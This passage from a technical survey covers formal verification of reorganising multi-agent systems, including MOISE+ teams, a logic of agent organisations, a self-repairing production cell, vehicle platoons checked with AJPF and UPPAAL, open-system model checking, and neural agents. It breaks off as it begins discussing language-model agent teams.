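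A third check is whether every mission will have the right number of agents, and whether those agents are obliged to commit to it. In the original MOISE+ team, exactly one agent must commit to m2 and exactly one to m3, but the specification obliges every midfielder to commit to both. The goals mention a left and a right midfielder. If these are different robots, then on a literal reading either one of them neglects an obligation or each mission has one agent too many. The designer could split the midfielder role in two, or end each obligation once its mission has an agent.

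These checks need little computation because they examine one organisation at a time, without exploring any runs. They therefore guarantee little about how the team will behave. A well-formed team can still deadlock, as the dining agents did, so the designer has to repeat any proof about behaviour for each new organisation.

### Commitments under the old roles

Reorganising takes time, and the team has to keep playing meanwhile. A plan of changes lists the edits in order, such as "add this role, then remove that one", and the organisation may break its own rules between edits. For example, when leadership passes from one robot to another, the team briefly has no leader if the manager removes the old one first, and two if it appoints the new one first. So "the team has exactly one leader" is not an invariant, even though it is true before and after the change.

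The manager could make both edits in one step, but if the robots receive the update at different times, two of them may still briefly act as leader.

An agent may also be in the middle of a task when the organisation changes. For example, a midfielder that has committed to m2 may have the ball when the new formation abolishes its role. Hübner and colleagues ask what should happen in such cases in their 2004 paper, and write that they know of no work on the question. They later say that plans of changes solve the implementation problem, but a plan only puts the edits to the specification in order and does not determine what happens to the midfielder's commitment. Picard and colleagues ask the same question again in their survey and leave it open.

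One policy is to wait until all current missions are finished, but if one of them never finishes, the team never reorganises. The manager could instead transfer the mission to another robot, provided that one is free and close enough to the ball. Or it could cancel the mission, as Drogoul and Collinot's shooter does with its contracts, and risk leaving the ball unattended. A designer can at least require that no commitment is forgotten:

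AG (committed → AF (achieved ∨ released))

On every run, each commitment ends in either success or release. The team can satisfy this property immediately by cancelling every commitment, so the designer should also check that the team can still reach its goal afterwards.

### Ability, responsibility and delegation

An obligation to score is worth little if the robot cannot kick. MOISE+ records what agents in each role must do, but not what they are able to do. Dignum and Dignum (2018), in *A Logic of Agent Organizations*, bring ability into the description. Their Logic of Agent Organizations extends CTL*, a temporal logic that includes formulas such as AG p and EF p. It distinguishes four ways in which an agent a can be related to an outcome φ:

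| Formula | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| C_a φ | Capability | a controls facts that can make φ true |
| G_a φ | Ability | a is capable of φ, and at least one next step that a influences leads to φ |
| H_a φ | Attempt | a is able to achieve φ, and every next step that a influences leads to φ |
| E_a φ | Successful action | a attempts φ and influences every possible next step |

A goalkeeper may be capable of clearing the ball but unable to do so while the ball is at the other end of the pitch. An attempt can also fail because another agent interferes.

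Dignum and Dignum reduce responsibility to initiative. A role has the initiative for φ if some agent playing it will eventually attempt φ, or will attempt to put another role in charge of φ. An agent whose role is in charge of a task can delegate that task only to a role that its own role has a link to.

They then define three conditions on an organisation. It is well-defined if some role has the initiative for every objective. It is successful if its agents, taken together, are also capable of achieving every objective. It is good if, whenever the agents are capable of something and some roles have the initiative for it, those roles have links to roles with capable agents. An organisation in which no role has the initiative for anything counts as good, because the third condition never applies. A designer therefore needs to check all three.

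Dignum and Dignum conclude that in a good organisation, someone eventually attempts every task for which a role has the initiative. Their definitions do not quite guarantee this, because handing a task on also counts as initiative, so two roles with links in both directions could pass it back and forth forever. A designer would have to forbid circular delegation or limit the number of handovers.

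Even then, the guarantee covers only the attempt, which may fail. Dignum and Dignum define a duty of supervision, which makes the role that delegated a task responsible for it again if the attempt fails. They assume agents always pursue the objectives of their roles, so the logic does not cover a robot that neglects its duties.

### Losing a monopolist and losing a shipper

In this logic, an organisation consists of its agents, roles, assignment of agents to roles, links, objectives, the roles in charge of those objectives, and what the organisation knows. Any of these can differ from one state to the next. A reorganisation operation changes one or more of them, for example by admitting an agent, removing a role, adding a link or putting a role in charge of an objective. *Towards formal semantics for reorganization* (Dignum and Dignum, 2006) aims to describe both the changes and the organisation's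 performance in one formal framework, because a designer needs both to judge whether a change is worth making.

Dignum and Dignum use the Dutch gas market as their example. Supplying gas takes three skills, each held by a different agent. The trader buys the gas, the shipper transports it at high pressure, and the local transport manager handles the local flow. A monopolist is in charge of the overall supply and has links to all three.

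When the government opens the market to competition, the monopolist disappears. The other three agents keep all their skills, but no role is in charge of supplying gas, and the links the monopolist used to delegate are gone too. Dignum and Dignum conclude that the organisation can no longer achieve its objective. Gas might still reach customers by luck, since the three agents still have their own tasks, but no one is responsible for coordinating those tasks.

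Their repair puts all three roles in charge of the supply and links each to the other two. The trader, for instance, can now buy gas, put the shipper in charge of transporting it, and put the local manager in charge of the local flow. If all three attempts succeed, the customers get their gas. This example assumes that the trader knows who can do what. Dignum and Dignum point out that without that knowledge, the agents might find the right division of work only by trial and error.

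A smaller repair, putting only the trader in charge with links to the other two roles, would meet the same conditions. It takes one new responsibility and two links instead of three responsibilities and six links. But the trader would then direct the others much as the monopolist did, whereas the full network lets any of the three start a deal.

The extra links do not protect the market against losing another agent. Suppose the shipper's agent leaves and nobody else can transport gas:

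| Organisation | Is a role in charge of the supply? | Do the agents have all three skills? | Can those in charge delegate to agents with the skills? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | yes | yes | yes |
| Monopolist removed | no | yes | no |
| Network of three roles | yes | yes | yes |
| Shipper's agent leaves the network | yes | no | no |
| New agent takes the shipper role | yes | yes | yes |

In the fourth row, supplying gas is impossible on every run, and no change to the links or responsibilities can make it possible again. The organisation has to admit a new agent that can transport gas, or one of the remaining agents has to acquire that skill. The organisation cannot give the vacant role to the trader, because in this logic an agent can take a role only if it already has the capabilities the role requires. A person chooses the repair in this example, whereas the production cell in the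 next case computes one automatically, with a proof that it works.

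## A production cell that reassigns roles after a failure

Computer scientists at the University of Augsburg designed a small factory cell that reconfigures itself when a tool breaks. It has three robots and two carts that carry workpieces between the robots. Every robot has a drill, a tool for inserting screws and a screwdriver, and can switch between them. Each workpiece must have a hole drilled, then a screw inserted, and then the screw tightened.

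Güdemann, Ortmeier and Reif (2006), in *Formal Modeling and Verification of Systems with Self-x Properties*, assume that changing tools takes time, so each robot normally uses only one. If the drilling robot's drill breaks, production stops, although the other two robots have working drills. In their example, the drilling and tightening robots swap jobs while the middle robot continues inserting screws. The carts must also change their routes, because otherwise all three steps would be available but in the wrong order.

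The system is free to decide which robot uses which tool and which robots each cart serves. The order of the steps is fixed, and so are the conditions that every new allocation must meet.

### A corridor of correct behaviour

The group calls its method the Restore Invariant Approach. Güdemann, Nafz and colleagues (2008), in *A Specification and Construction Paradigm for Organic Computing Systems*, apply it to any system in which agents pass items along and work on them. It has five steps:

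1. The designers write constraints on the state of the system. Together, these constraints form one condition, INV. The states in which INV holds are the "corridor of correct behaviour".
2. While INV holds, the robots work normally and the repair software only monitors them.
3. When INV becomes false, the repair software tells the affected robots to stop.
4. It searches for a new allocation of roles that makes INV true again.
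5. It gives the robots their new roles and lets them restart.

The name INV, short for "invariant", is slightly misleading because a broken tool can make INV false at any moment. The group uses the name because the system's goal is to keep INV true.

For the three-robot cell, Nafz, Steghöfer and colleagues (2013), in *Formal Modeling and Verification of Self-\* Systems Based on Observer/Controller-Architectures*, write two constraints:

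(1) ∀ w ∈ cell, ∀ t ∈ w.task: ∃ r ∈ robots: r.assignedTool = t

(2) ∀ r ∈ robots: r.assignedTool ∈ r.availableTools

The first means that for every workpiece in the cell, some robot is using each tool the piece needs. The second means that no robot has orders to use a tool it lacks. Neither mentions the carts, so the 2008 version adds constraints on routes, including this one:

(3) for all agents a and b: a hands pieces to b → b accepts pieces from a

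Further constraints track which steps a piece has already had, so that the roles form a chain in the right order.

### Tracing a tool failure

In the example that Güdemann and colleagues follow, robot A inserts screws, robot B drills and robot C tightens. A's drill breaks, but constraint 2 is still true because A is not using its drill, so the cell keeps working. Then A's inserting tool breaks too. A is now assigned a tool it does not have, so constraint 2 is false and the repair begins.

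With one tool per robot, there are only six allocations to consider:

| A | B | C | After A loses its drill | After A also loses its inserting tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inserts | drills | tightens | valid, in use | invalid |
| inserts | tightens | drills | valid | invalid |
| tightens | drills | inserts | valid | valid |
| tightens | inserts | drills | valid | valid |
| drills | inserts | tightens | invalid | invalid |
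| drills | tightens | inserts | invalid | invalid |

Two allocations are left. The simpler one swaps the jobs of A and C and leaves B drilling. The cart that ran from B to A must now run from B to C, and the other cart from C to A.

The cell has nine tools, and repair is still possible after any two of them break. Three failures can make it impossible, for example if all three drills break or if one robot loses all its tools. Repair can also be impossible when at least one tool of each kind still works. If A and B both lose their drill and their inserting tool, only C can drill or insert, and it cannot do both under the one-tool rule.

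A designer can relax that rule. Güdemann and colleagues mention letting one robot do two steps, which keeps the cell running at a much lower speed. *How to Design and Implement Self-organising Resource-Flow Systems* (Seebach, Nafz and colleagues, 2011) describes a more general model, in which a repair exists as long as each tool the task needs still works on at least one agent and the agents with those tools can pass pieces to each other. Under that model, C could drill and insert, and A or B could tighten. Whether the cell can be repaired therefore depends partly on the constraints its designer chose.

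### Unfinished pieces

MOISE+ left open what should happen to an agent's unfinished task when the organisation changes. In the 2006 model of the cell, a change sends all the pieces back to the entrance with a record of the steps they have had, and each robot lets through any piece that has already had that robot's step. The model treats each step as either done or not done, so it does not cover a half-drilled hole.

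The robots stand still during a repair. This would be wasteful in a larger plant, so the agents that Seebach and colleagues describe stop only their work on the task that the failure affects. Any other repair request that arrives in the meantime waits in a queue.

Nafz and colleagues apply the same method to a system that cannot stop, a group of small power plants whose output has to match demand. The plants keep following the old schedule while the software calculates a new one.

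### The first proof

Güdemann and colleagues checked the cell with SMV, a model checker. Their model describes the robots, carts and workpieces, and any tool may break or recover at any time. Instead of a repair algorithm, the model has a controller that picks an arbitrary allocation, which they assume is valid whenever a valid one exists. The results therefore apply to any algorithm that meets this assumption.

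SMV confirmed that no piece ever goes through the steps in the wrong order. It also confirmed a liveness property:

AG (a valid allocation exists → AF the piece has had all three steps)

This result can hold only if something limits the failures. Read literally, it means that a piece will be finished even if every drill breaks a moment later and never recovers, which is impossible. Güdemann and colleagues describe the result more modestly, as true for as long as processing remains possible. Nafz and colleagues later wrote that nobody can ensure progress if failures may happen arbitrarily often.

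### Relying on the other components

The SMV result covers one cell with three robots. To cover any number of robots, the group used rely/guarantee reasoning, which Jones, Misra and Chandy developed in the early 1980s. For each component, the designer states what behaviour it relies on from the others and what behaviour it guarantees in return. The proof for the whole system uses only these statements, so it does not depend on how each component works internally.

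Nafz and colleagues apply this to a safety property that they call correct processing:

∀ w ∈ cell: w.state ⊑ w.task, and ∀ w ∈ storage: w.state = w.task

Here w.state is the list of steps a piece has had, and ⊑ means "is the beginning of". The property requires that every piece in the cell has had the first steps of its task (possibly none yet) in the right order, and that every piece that has left has had every step. Unlike INV, it must hold even while a tool is broken.

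| Component | Relies on | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot | Its assigned tool changes only during a repair. The other components preserve correct processing. | It never changes its own assigned tool. It preserves correct processing. During a repair it does nothing, and it does not end the repair itself. |
| Repair software | The robots do not start or end a repair themselves. They preserve correct processing. | It changes assigned tools only during a repair. INV holds whenever it lets a robot restart. It preserves correct processing. |

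Each robot also guarantees that it will not change the other robots' variables. With that addition, each component relies only on what the other components guarantee.

The robots and the repair software depend on each other, but the argument avoids circularity by going one step at a time. If some component broke its guarantee, there would be a first step at which this happened. Up to then, all the other components would have kept their guarantees, so this one would have had everything it relied on. But the proof about that component shows that it keeps its guarantee under those conditions, so there can be no such first step.

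The theorem behind this argument also requires, among other things, that what a component relies on must still hold after the others take several steps in a row, because a slow robot may miss an entire repair between two of its own actions. Events outside the system must not break it either. Since the surroundings may change the list of available tools in any way, no robot can rely on its tools staying intact. The proof therefore covers any tool breaking at any time.

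The group proved the theorem with KIV, an interactive theorem prover, in which a person guides the proof and the program checks each step. A new system needs only the proofs about its individual components, and one proof covers all robots that run the same program. The result holds for any finite number of robots, even if some join or leave during the run, whereas a FIEVeL model has a fixed number of agents. However, someone has to find suitable statements for each component and guide the prover, while with SMV an engineer supplies only the model and the formula.

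### Checking the answer instead of the algorithm

The table still lacks a justification for one entry, the guarantee that INV holds whenever the repair software lets a robot restart. The direct way to justify it would be to verify the algorithm that searches for the new allocation, but Fischer, Nafz and colleagues explain in *Ensuring Correct Self-Reconfiguration in Safety-Critical Applications by Verified Result Checking* (2011) why they did not try. One of their two algorithms is Kodkod, a general constraint solver with about 40,000 lines of code. The other is a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate allocations and can return an invalid one.

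They instead verified a small program that checks the answer. Constraint problems of this kind are NP-complete in general, so an answer is much easier to check than to find. For constraint 2, the checker looks up whether each robot has the tool it is supposed to use. If the answer violates a constraint, the checker blocks it. The algorithm can then try again, with the rejected answer ruled out if necessary, or another algorithm can take over.

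Fischer and colleagues illustrate the proof with the checker for their version of constraint 2. It consists of five short procedures, most of which work through a list. They proved in KIV that the checker always finishes and accepts an allocation exactly when the constraint holds. The proof took five lemmas of about 25 steps each, and KIV automated 77% of it. Verifying 40,000 lines of solver code would have been a far larger job. The designers can also replace the solver at any time without repeating the proof.

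The proof covers the checker as written in KIV's notation. The running system uses a Java version that the group translated from it, procedure by procedure, and a mistake in the translation could still let a bad allocation through. AJPF avoided this gap for the dining agents by running their actual programs.

A checker can stop a wrong answer, but it cannot make the algorithm find a right one. This matters for the specification of repair in Nafz, Seebach and colleagues (2011), *Constraining Self-organisation Through Corridors of Correct Behaviour*, which in the notation used so far is:

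AG (¬INV → AF (INV ∨ Θ))

The specification requires that whenever INV is false, it eventually becomes true again or Θ holds, where Θ is a condition under which the system may give up. If the designer sets Θ to "false", every repair must succeed, which is impossible once all the drills have broken. If Θ means "the algorithm reported that it found no solution", an algorithm that always gives up meets the specification. A more useful choice is "no valid allocation exists", but then someone has to prove, without help from the checker, that the algorithm finds an allocation whenever there is one.

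### Repair by a few neighbours

With a single controller, the whole cell depends on one program. A central search also becomes slow in large systems, because the number of possible allocations can grow exponentially. In Güdemann and colleagues' simulation of three robots, five carts and two stores, a solver needed a couple of seconds.

In *Decentralized Reconfiguration for Self-Organizing Resource-Flow Systems Based on Local Knowledge* (Anders, Seebach and colleagues, 2011), the agents near a failure repair the system themselves. The paper's example is a car production line where robot R2 inserts the motor and R3 then attaches the exhaust. When R2 loses the ability to insert motors, it does not know which robot could replace it, because it knows only the agents it exchanges car bodies with.

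R2 starts a group, called a coalition, and invites the cart that takes car bodies from it to R3. That cart can't insert motors, but it knows R3, which can. R3 could do both jobs, or R2 and R3 could swap jobs. R2 chooses the swap because spreading the work over more robots should increase output. It then invites the carts on either side, so that car bodies arrive at R3 first and leave from R2. The coalition's five members receive their new roles, and the coalition dissolves. The rest of the line has kept working throughout.

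Anders and colleagues argue that a repair inside the coalition restores INV for the whole system. This holds if the system was in order before the failure, the solver that calculates the new roles works correctly, and nothing else fails outside the coalition in the meantime. The last assumption is a strong one for a factory where something has already failed. If two coalitions working on the same task meet, they merge under one leader, so the method can handle some simultaneous failures, but the argument does not cover all of them.

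A coalition may have to grow until it includes every agent. It can also fail to find an existing solution if no chain of neighbours connects it to the agent it needs. A central controller with information about all the agents could find that solution.

Anders and colleagues measured how much work a repair takes by breaking one ability of an arbitrary agent in randomly generated systems. Ten of these systems had 24 agents, with between 2 and 12 abilities per agent. When redundancy was highest, coalitions had about four members, which is nearly the minimum for this kind of failure. When there were fewer spare abilities, coalitions were larger and took longer to form. A second test used systems of 8, 16 and 24 agents with the same number of abilities per agent, and coalitions were larger in systems with more agents.

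These results support the claim that repairs stay local when there is plenty of redundancy. But the tests covered only two systems for each setting, and the reported times exclude the solver's running time. The tests also did not measure how often a coalition failed to find a solution that existed, or what happened when something else broke during a repair.

### Faults in the repair software

The Augsburg group later tested repair software for the production cell by describing the intended behaviour a second time, in a separate test model, and comparing the two. The tests broke tools and blocked routes in more and more combinations, up to the point where no repair was possible. They revealed six faults, mostly misreadings of the requirements. Two were in the code that passed data between the solver and the cell. The other four show which kinds of fault a result checker can catch:

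| Fault | Consequence | Would a result checker catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The solver treated an indirect route as a direct one | It used connections that did not exist | Yes, if it checks the routes |
| The solver treated two-way routes as one-way | It missed valid allocations | No |
| The solver limited how many roles could form a chain | It declared a repairable cell beyond repair | No |
| The monitor lacked a constraint on connections | It could miss the failure of a cart in use | No, because no repair would start |

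The three solver faults were found when few or no valid allocations were left. Tests with one or two broken tools might have missed them, so it makes sense to focus testing on cases where repair is only just possible.

### Remaining risks

If tools break faster than the software can reallocate them, the cell spends all its time in repair. The correct-processing property still holds, because even a cell that never finishes a piece satisfies it. Nafz and colleagues consider safety properties the most important for such systems and leave progress to future work. To prove progress, they would have to assume a limit on how often failures happen, and they note that a realistic limit is hard to find.

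The constraints may also be incomplete. When Güdemann and colleagues simulated the cell, they found that new routes could make the carts collide, because the constraints did not account for the floor layout. The 2006 model included a proof that two carts are never in the same position, but each route in that model has only three positions (behind one robot, between two robots and in front of the next), so carts on different routes cannot meet. In 2008 the group had found no counterexample to its general set of constraints but had not proved the set correct. A result checker cannot catch errors caused by a missing constraint, because it tests only the constraints it is given.

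Finally, the proof assumes that every component keeps its guarantees. If a robot goes on drilling after the order to stop, the theorem no longer applies, and the repair software may change that robot's role while it is still drilling. The system also has to detect broken tools. If a drill snaps and no sensor detects it, the robot still makes the drilling movements and the software records the piece as drilled. The piece then moves on to the next robot without a hole, even though INV and correct processing both remain true in the model.

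## Vehicle platoons that members join and leave

The repair software in the production cell could stop the robots before it changed their roles. Vehicles on a motorway have to keep moving while their group changes, so a designer also needs to know how long each change takes.

Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning*, checked the software for a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow each other at short distances. A professional driver controls the lead vehicle, and the followers control their own speed and steering. A vehicle may ask to join at any position, and a follower may ask to leave at any time. The order of the messages is fixed, and except in an emergency, no vehicle joins or leaves without the leader's permission.

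### Joining in front of vehicle X

Suppose car C wants to join in front of a follower, X. The distances below come from an earlier version of the study with the same title (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016).

1. C sends the leader a request that names the position it wants.
2. If the platoon is below its maximum length, the leader tells X to drop back.
3. When X has opened a gap of about 17 metres, the leader sends C an agreement.
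4. C's driver changes lanes by hand.
5. C's software takes over the speed and approaches the vehicle ahead.
6. Once that vehicle is less than 20 metres away, the software takes over the steering too, and C reports to the leader.
7. The leader tells X to close the gap to about 5 metres, and then confirms that C has joined.

To leave, a follower asks for permission, drops back to the maximum gap, returns control of speed and steering to its driver, changes lanes and reports to the leader.

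The leader handles one request at a time. Otherwise, one vehicle might open a gap to leave while the vehicle behind it opened another for a newcomer. After the departure, the platoon would have a very long gap and might hit the newcomer while trying to close it.

### Separate checks for decisions and timing

In each vehicle, ordinary control software handles speed and steering, and a separate BDI agent makes the decisions. A third component translates between them, for example by turning a stream of distance measurements into the belief "close enough". The agent has several plans for joining and picks one based on its beliefs. If the leader withdraws its agreement halfway through, the agent returns control to the driver and asks again.

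AJPF, the checker that ran the dining agents' programs, can run this agent too, but it is too slow for a whole platoon and cannot measure time. UPPAAL is a model checker for timed automata, which are graphs of states with clocks attached. It can check time limits, but it has no way to represent beliefs. Kamali and colleagues therefore split the work:

| | Decisions | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | AJPF | UPPAAL |
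| Agents | the actual program of one follower | a leader and three followers, reduced to their messages and commands |
| Vehicles and communication | simple models without times | models with clocks |
| Time taken | about 20 minutes | under 3 seconds |

The 2016 version reported that the AJPF check took about 12 hours, and the conclusion of the 2017 article still mentions 12 hours for some properties. UPPAAL was fast because the leader handles only one request at a time, which leaves few possible orders of events.

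To reduce the agent for UPPAAL, the researchers used AJPF to record everything the follower's program could do, which gave 1,396 states and 2,361 transitions. An algorithm then deleted the internal beliefs and intentions and kept only what the agent receives and sends. The algorithm removed the 650 states this left empty, and merging equivalent states brought the total down to 34. The researchers then built a 29-state UPPAAL automaton from this by hand.

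In the timed model, a lane change takes 15 to 25 seconds and may fail. Opening a gap and approaching the vehicle ahead each take 5 to 15 seconds.

### What the checks established

These are some of the properties that hold:

| Property | Kind | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never starts a lane change before it believes it has the leader's agreement | safety | AJPF |
| The agent never turns on automatic steering unless it believes it is close enough to the vehicle ahead | safety | AJPF |
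| If requests to join always lead to an agreement, the agent eventually starts the lane change | liveness | AJPF |
| A vehicle has an agreement only if X has opened the gap | safety | UPPAAL |
| After a request to join, X eventually opens the gap | liveness | UPPAAL |
| Every completed join took 50 to 90 seconds | time limit | UPPAAL |
| Every completed departure took 30 to 50 seconds | time limit | UPPAAL |

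The time limits apply only to manoeuvres that finish, so a car whose driver never manages to change lanes does not violate them. The published step durations add up to between 30 and 70 seconds for a join and between 20 and 40 for a departure. The fastest of these would fall below the lower limits, so the UPPAAL model must contain further delays or use other settings.

The AJPF properties are about what the agent believes. If a faulty sensor reports that the vehicle ahead is close, the agent may turn on automatic steering at the wrong distance without violating any property in the table.

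### Where the combined argument could break

Kamali and colleagues sketch a proof that, under several conditions, the complete system has both sets of properties if each agent passes the decision check with simplified surroundings and the platoon passes the timing check with simplified agents.

One is that the simplified surroundings allow everything the real ones do. Removing the clocks lets a lane change that took 15 to 25 seconds take any length of time, so the model keeps every real run and adds others. Any property that holds on all the model's runs therefore holds on all the real ones. This reasoning doesn't work for reachability, because the only run that reaches the goal might be one the clocks would have ruled out.

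Another condition is that no property combines time with belief. Neither checker can verify, for example, that "C believes within five seconds that it has an agreement". The agent must also reason so quickly that its computing time does not matter.

The simplified agent must behave towards the others exactly as the program does, but the automaton was built by hand and may not match the program. For the 2016 version, the researchers reduced this risk by describing the automaton's behaviour in temporal formulas and checking the agent's code against them.

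The argument failed in how it modelled the agent's surroundings. Feeding the agent random inputs would have made the AJPF check infeasible, so Kamali and colleagues supplied only inputs they considered realistic. In their first model of the vehicle, every lane change the agent ordered succeeded. The agent had no plans for a failed lane change, and AJPF could not detect this because no run in the model contained a failure. Testing in a driving simulator revealed the fault. The researchers also ran the verified code on small outdoor rovers, but such tests cannot rule out other omissions.

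The checks also assume reliable communication. If the leader receives no report from C in time, it treats the lane change as failed and tells X to close the gap. If C had changed lanes but its report was lost, the leader would be telling X to close a gap that C now occupied. X's distance control, which neither checker examined, would then have to prevent a collision.

The platoon is meant to dissolve when communication is bad, but the verified program does not include that procedure, so the proof does not cover it. When the researchers added it, together with a procedure for coping with temporary delays, the state space grew so much that AJPF could not verify any property.

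### Adding lane changes to the proof

*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) added a controller for lane changes. Each vehicle reserves the stretch of road it occupies plus its braking distance. Before changing lanes, it claims the space it wants, much like using an indicator. It may reserve that space only if its claim doesn't overlap with any other vehicle's claim or reservation. If an overlap lasts too long, the vehicle gives up the lane change.

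The agent's program stayed almost the same, so the researchers did not need to run AJPF again. For a leader and four followers, UPPAAL confirmed that the system cannot deadlock, that vehicles can join and leave, and that the earlier time limits still hold. The researchers ruled out collisions by reusing an existing proof from the theorem prover Isabelle.

That proof assumes that all vehicles, including those outside the platoon, keep their distance and follow the rule about claims. It therefore doesn't cover a driver who cuts in without making a claim. The give-way norm on the ring road likewise worked only if both taxis obeyed it.

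The leader is fixed in both studies. *Formal verification of the on-the-fly vehicle platooning protocol* (Mallozzi, Sciancalepore and Pelliccione) uses timed automata to check a protocol in which the vehicles negotiate who leads.

### From three followers to any number

UPPAAL checks one platoon length at a time. Engineers can add vehicles and repeat the check, but a result for three followers does not carry over to twelve. For instance, the leader has to refuse a newcomer when the platoon is full, but a model with three followers never reaches that situation if the maximum is ten.

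Parameterised model checking tests whether a property holds for any number of agents, when all the agents are copies of one template. The rely/guarantee proof for the production cell also covered any number of robots, but a person had to guide it. *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems* cites a 1986 result by Apt and Kozen that the general problem is undecidable, so no automatic method can work in every case.

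For some types of system, though, there is a cutoff, a number of agents large enough to show every behaviour that matters. If S(n) is the system with n agents, then c is a cutoff when, for every property φ in the chosen logic:

S(c) satisfies φ ⇔ S(n) satisfies φ for all n ≥ c

An ordinary model checker then only has to test the systems with up to c agents.

Checking a small number of agents can be enough to rule out a fault in a larger group. For example, suppose a tunnel has room for one train, and a train may enter only when the light is green. The light turns red when a train enters and green when one leaves. Now suppose that two of fifty trains could end up in the tunnel together. Before the first time this happened, any other train that had entered must also have left, turning the light green again. The two trains could therefore make the same moves if the other 48 were removed, and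 the fault would appear with just two trains. So if a check of two trains finds no such fault, there is none with fifty.

This argument works because the light does not count trains. A platoon leader that enforces a maximum length has to count its vehicles, so any cutoff would have to be large enough to include a full platoon.

*Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) identifies three classes of system that differ in how agents interact with each other and with their environment, and gives procedures for finding cutoffs in each. Cutoffs do not always exist, so these procedures cannot settle every case.

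### Agents that enter and leave during a run

Parameterised model checking allows any number of agents, but the number stays the same throughout a run, so it does not fit an open system, where agents come and go. *Finite Abstractions for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Grossi and Lomuscio, 2015) presents a theory for open systems, and *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) adds procedures and a working tool, MCMAS-OP.

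They first prove that the general problem is undecidable for open systems too. Their proof simulates a lossy counter machine, an abstract computer whose stored numbers can drop at any moment. Groups of agents represent the stored numbers, and a number drops when an agent leaves. No algorithm can decide whether such a machine always halts from every starting state, so no algorithm can check every open system.

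The problem becomes decidable for what the paper calls collective systems, which meet these restrictions:

- All agents are copies of one template. The method could be extended to a fixed number of templates.
- An agent can react to which actions the agents take, but not to who takes them or how many do. If three robots go left, right and left, each can respond only to the fact that some went left and some went right.
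- Any number of agents may join during a run, but not infinitely many.
- The property must be about all runs and must not refer to "the next step".

The ban on infinitely many arrivals does not affect safety properties, because a violation takes only finitely many steps, but it excludes runs in which a car waits for ever because new arrivals keep going first. The restriction to properties that must hold on all runs is more limiting, because it rules out reachability properties such as "a car can always still join".

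To check an open system, the tool turns it into one with a fixed number of agents by giving each agent two extra states, one for before it joins and one for after it leaves. Joining and leaving then become ordinary actions, although an agent that has left cannot return. Kouvaros and colleagues prove that the open system has a property exactly when the converted system has it for every number of agents.

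The tunnel requires handshakes between particular agents, which collective systems exclude. The paper therefore defines a second class, interleaved systems, in which one action happens at a time, performed by one agent alone, by one agent together with the environment, or by everyone together. Verification is still undecidable for this class, so the procedure sometimes returns no answer. A cutoff known for the system without arrivals and departures still holds with them if newcomers wait for a joint action and then continue in the same state as everyone else.

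The researchers tested one example from each class:

| | Robots on a track | Trains at a tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Class | collective | interleaved |
| Reachable states | 1.49 million | 45 |
| Time to build the model | 30 s | 0.0023 s |
| Memory | 199 MB | 31 MB |
| Properties that hold | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The track has only four positions, and each robot's sensor may be wrong by one position. The robots must stop in the target area, which is positions 2 and 3, and never reach position 4. The tool confirmed that, for any number of robots, every robot that halts is in the target area and every robot in that area stays there until it leaves the system.

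The tool confirmed that two trains are never in the tunnel together. The property AG (red → AF green), which means that a red light always turns green eventually, failed. Kouvaros and colleagues explain that if a train leaves the system while in the tunnel, it never signals its exit, and the light stays red for ever. In the version of the model that the paper gives in full, a train may also wait in the tunnel indefinitely, so the property would fail even if no train ever left the system.

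These methods do not directly extend the results to platoons of arbitrary length. Joining a platoon requires a handshake with the leader, so it does not fit the collective class. In the interleaved class, the environment learns which action took place but not which agent took it, so a leader modelled as the environment could not tell X in particular to drop back. Neither class has clocks for the time limits. The tool's download page, Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems*, describes MCMAS-OP as experimental.

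### Agents that use neural networks

The platoon agents choose from plans that a programmer wrote. Agents that learn often use neural networks, whose inputs and outputs are real numbers, so a checker cannot list all their states.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) uses the fact that many networks consist of linear pieces. A solver can then determine whether any permitted sequence of events leads to a forbidden state within, say, ten steps. This question is decidable, but without a step limit it is undecidable in general. For properties without a limit, the method searches for a run that ends in a loop, or for an invariant that each step preserves, which settles only some cases. In tests on standard learning environments, the method was up to ten times faster than earlier ones on properties with a step limit, and it verified some properties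 without one. The number of agents has to be known in advance.

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) allows any number of agents, but only for properties with a step limit. Each agent uses a neural network for perception and conventional code to choose its actions. The paper reduces the problem to a system with a limited number of agents and tests the method on a guarding game. Both studies fix the number of agents during a run, so neither covers a learning agent that joins halfway through.

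*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) relaxes the assumption that a model's probabilities are known exactly, since they may, for example, be estimates from data. A designer could use such a model to work out how likely a join is to succeed, given a rough estimate of how often drivers fail to change lanes. Allowing for the uncertainty does not make checking harder in the worst case.

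*On Angels and Demons* (2026) addresses what it describes as a limit on the use of model checking, the assumption that the model stays the same. In its logics, a "demon" permanently removes connections from a graph and an "angel" adds them, each within a budget. The demon's deletions could represent communication links failing during a join, which the platoon study assumed would not happen.

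## Teams of language-model agents with assigned or self-chosen roles

A language-model agent makes decisions by giving a description of its situation, called a prompt, to a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. Unlike the platoon agents, it has no list of plans that a checker could work through. The same prompt can produce different decisions on different runs, and these networks are too large to search exhaustively. Researchers therefore run teams many times and average the results. These averages can show that one arrangement usually works better than another, but they cannot prove that something never happens.

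### Four protocols

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested what teams of language-model agents gain from organising themselves. The three series of experiments included about 20,810 runs, with eight language models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks were invented office problems. An easy one was to review the security of a piece of software, and the hardest involved a chief executive, lawyers and a finance director who wanted incompatible things.

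The main comparison is between four protocols:

| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | What agents know when they start work | Pilot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for everybody | The coordinator's instructions | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each agent for itself, in a fixed speaking order | The finished work of all earlier agents | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Each agent for itself, after all have announced their intentions | The others' intentions | 0.510 |
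| Shared | Each agent for itself, all at the same time | Who held which role in past tasks | 0.503 |

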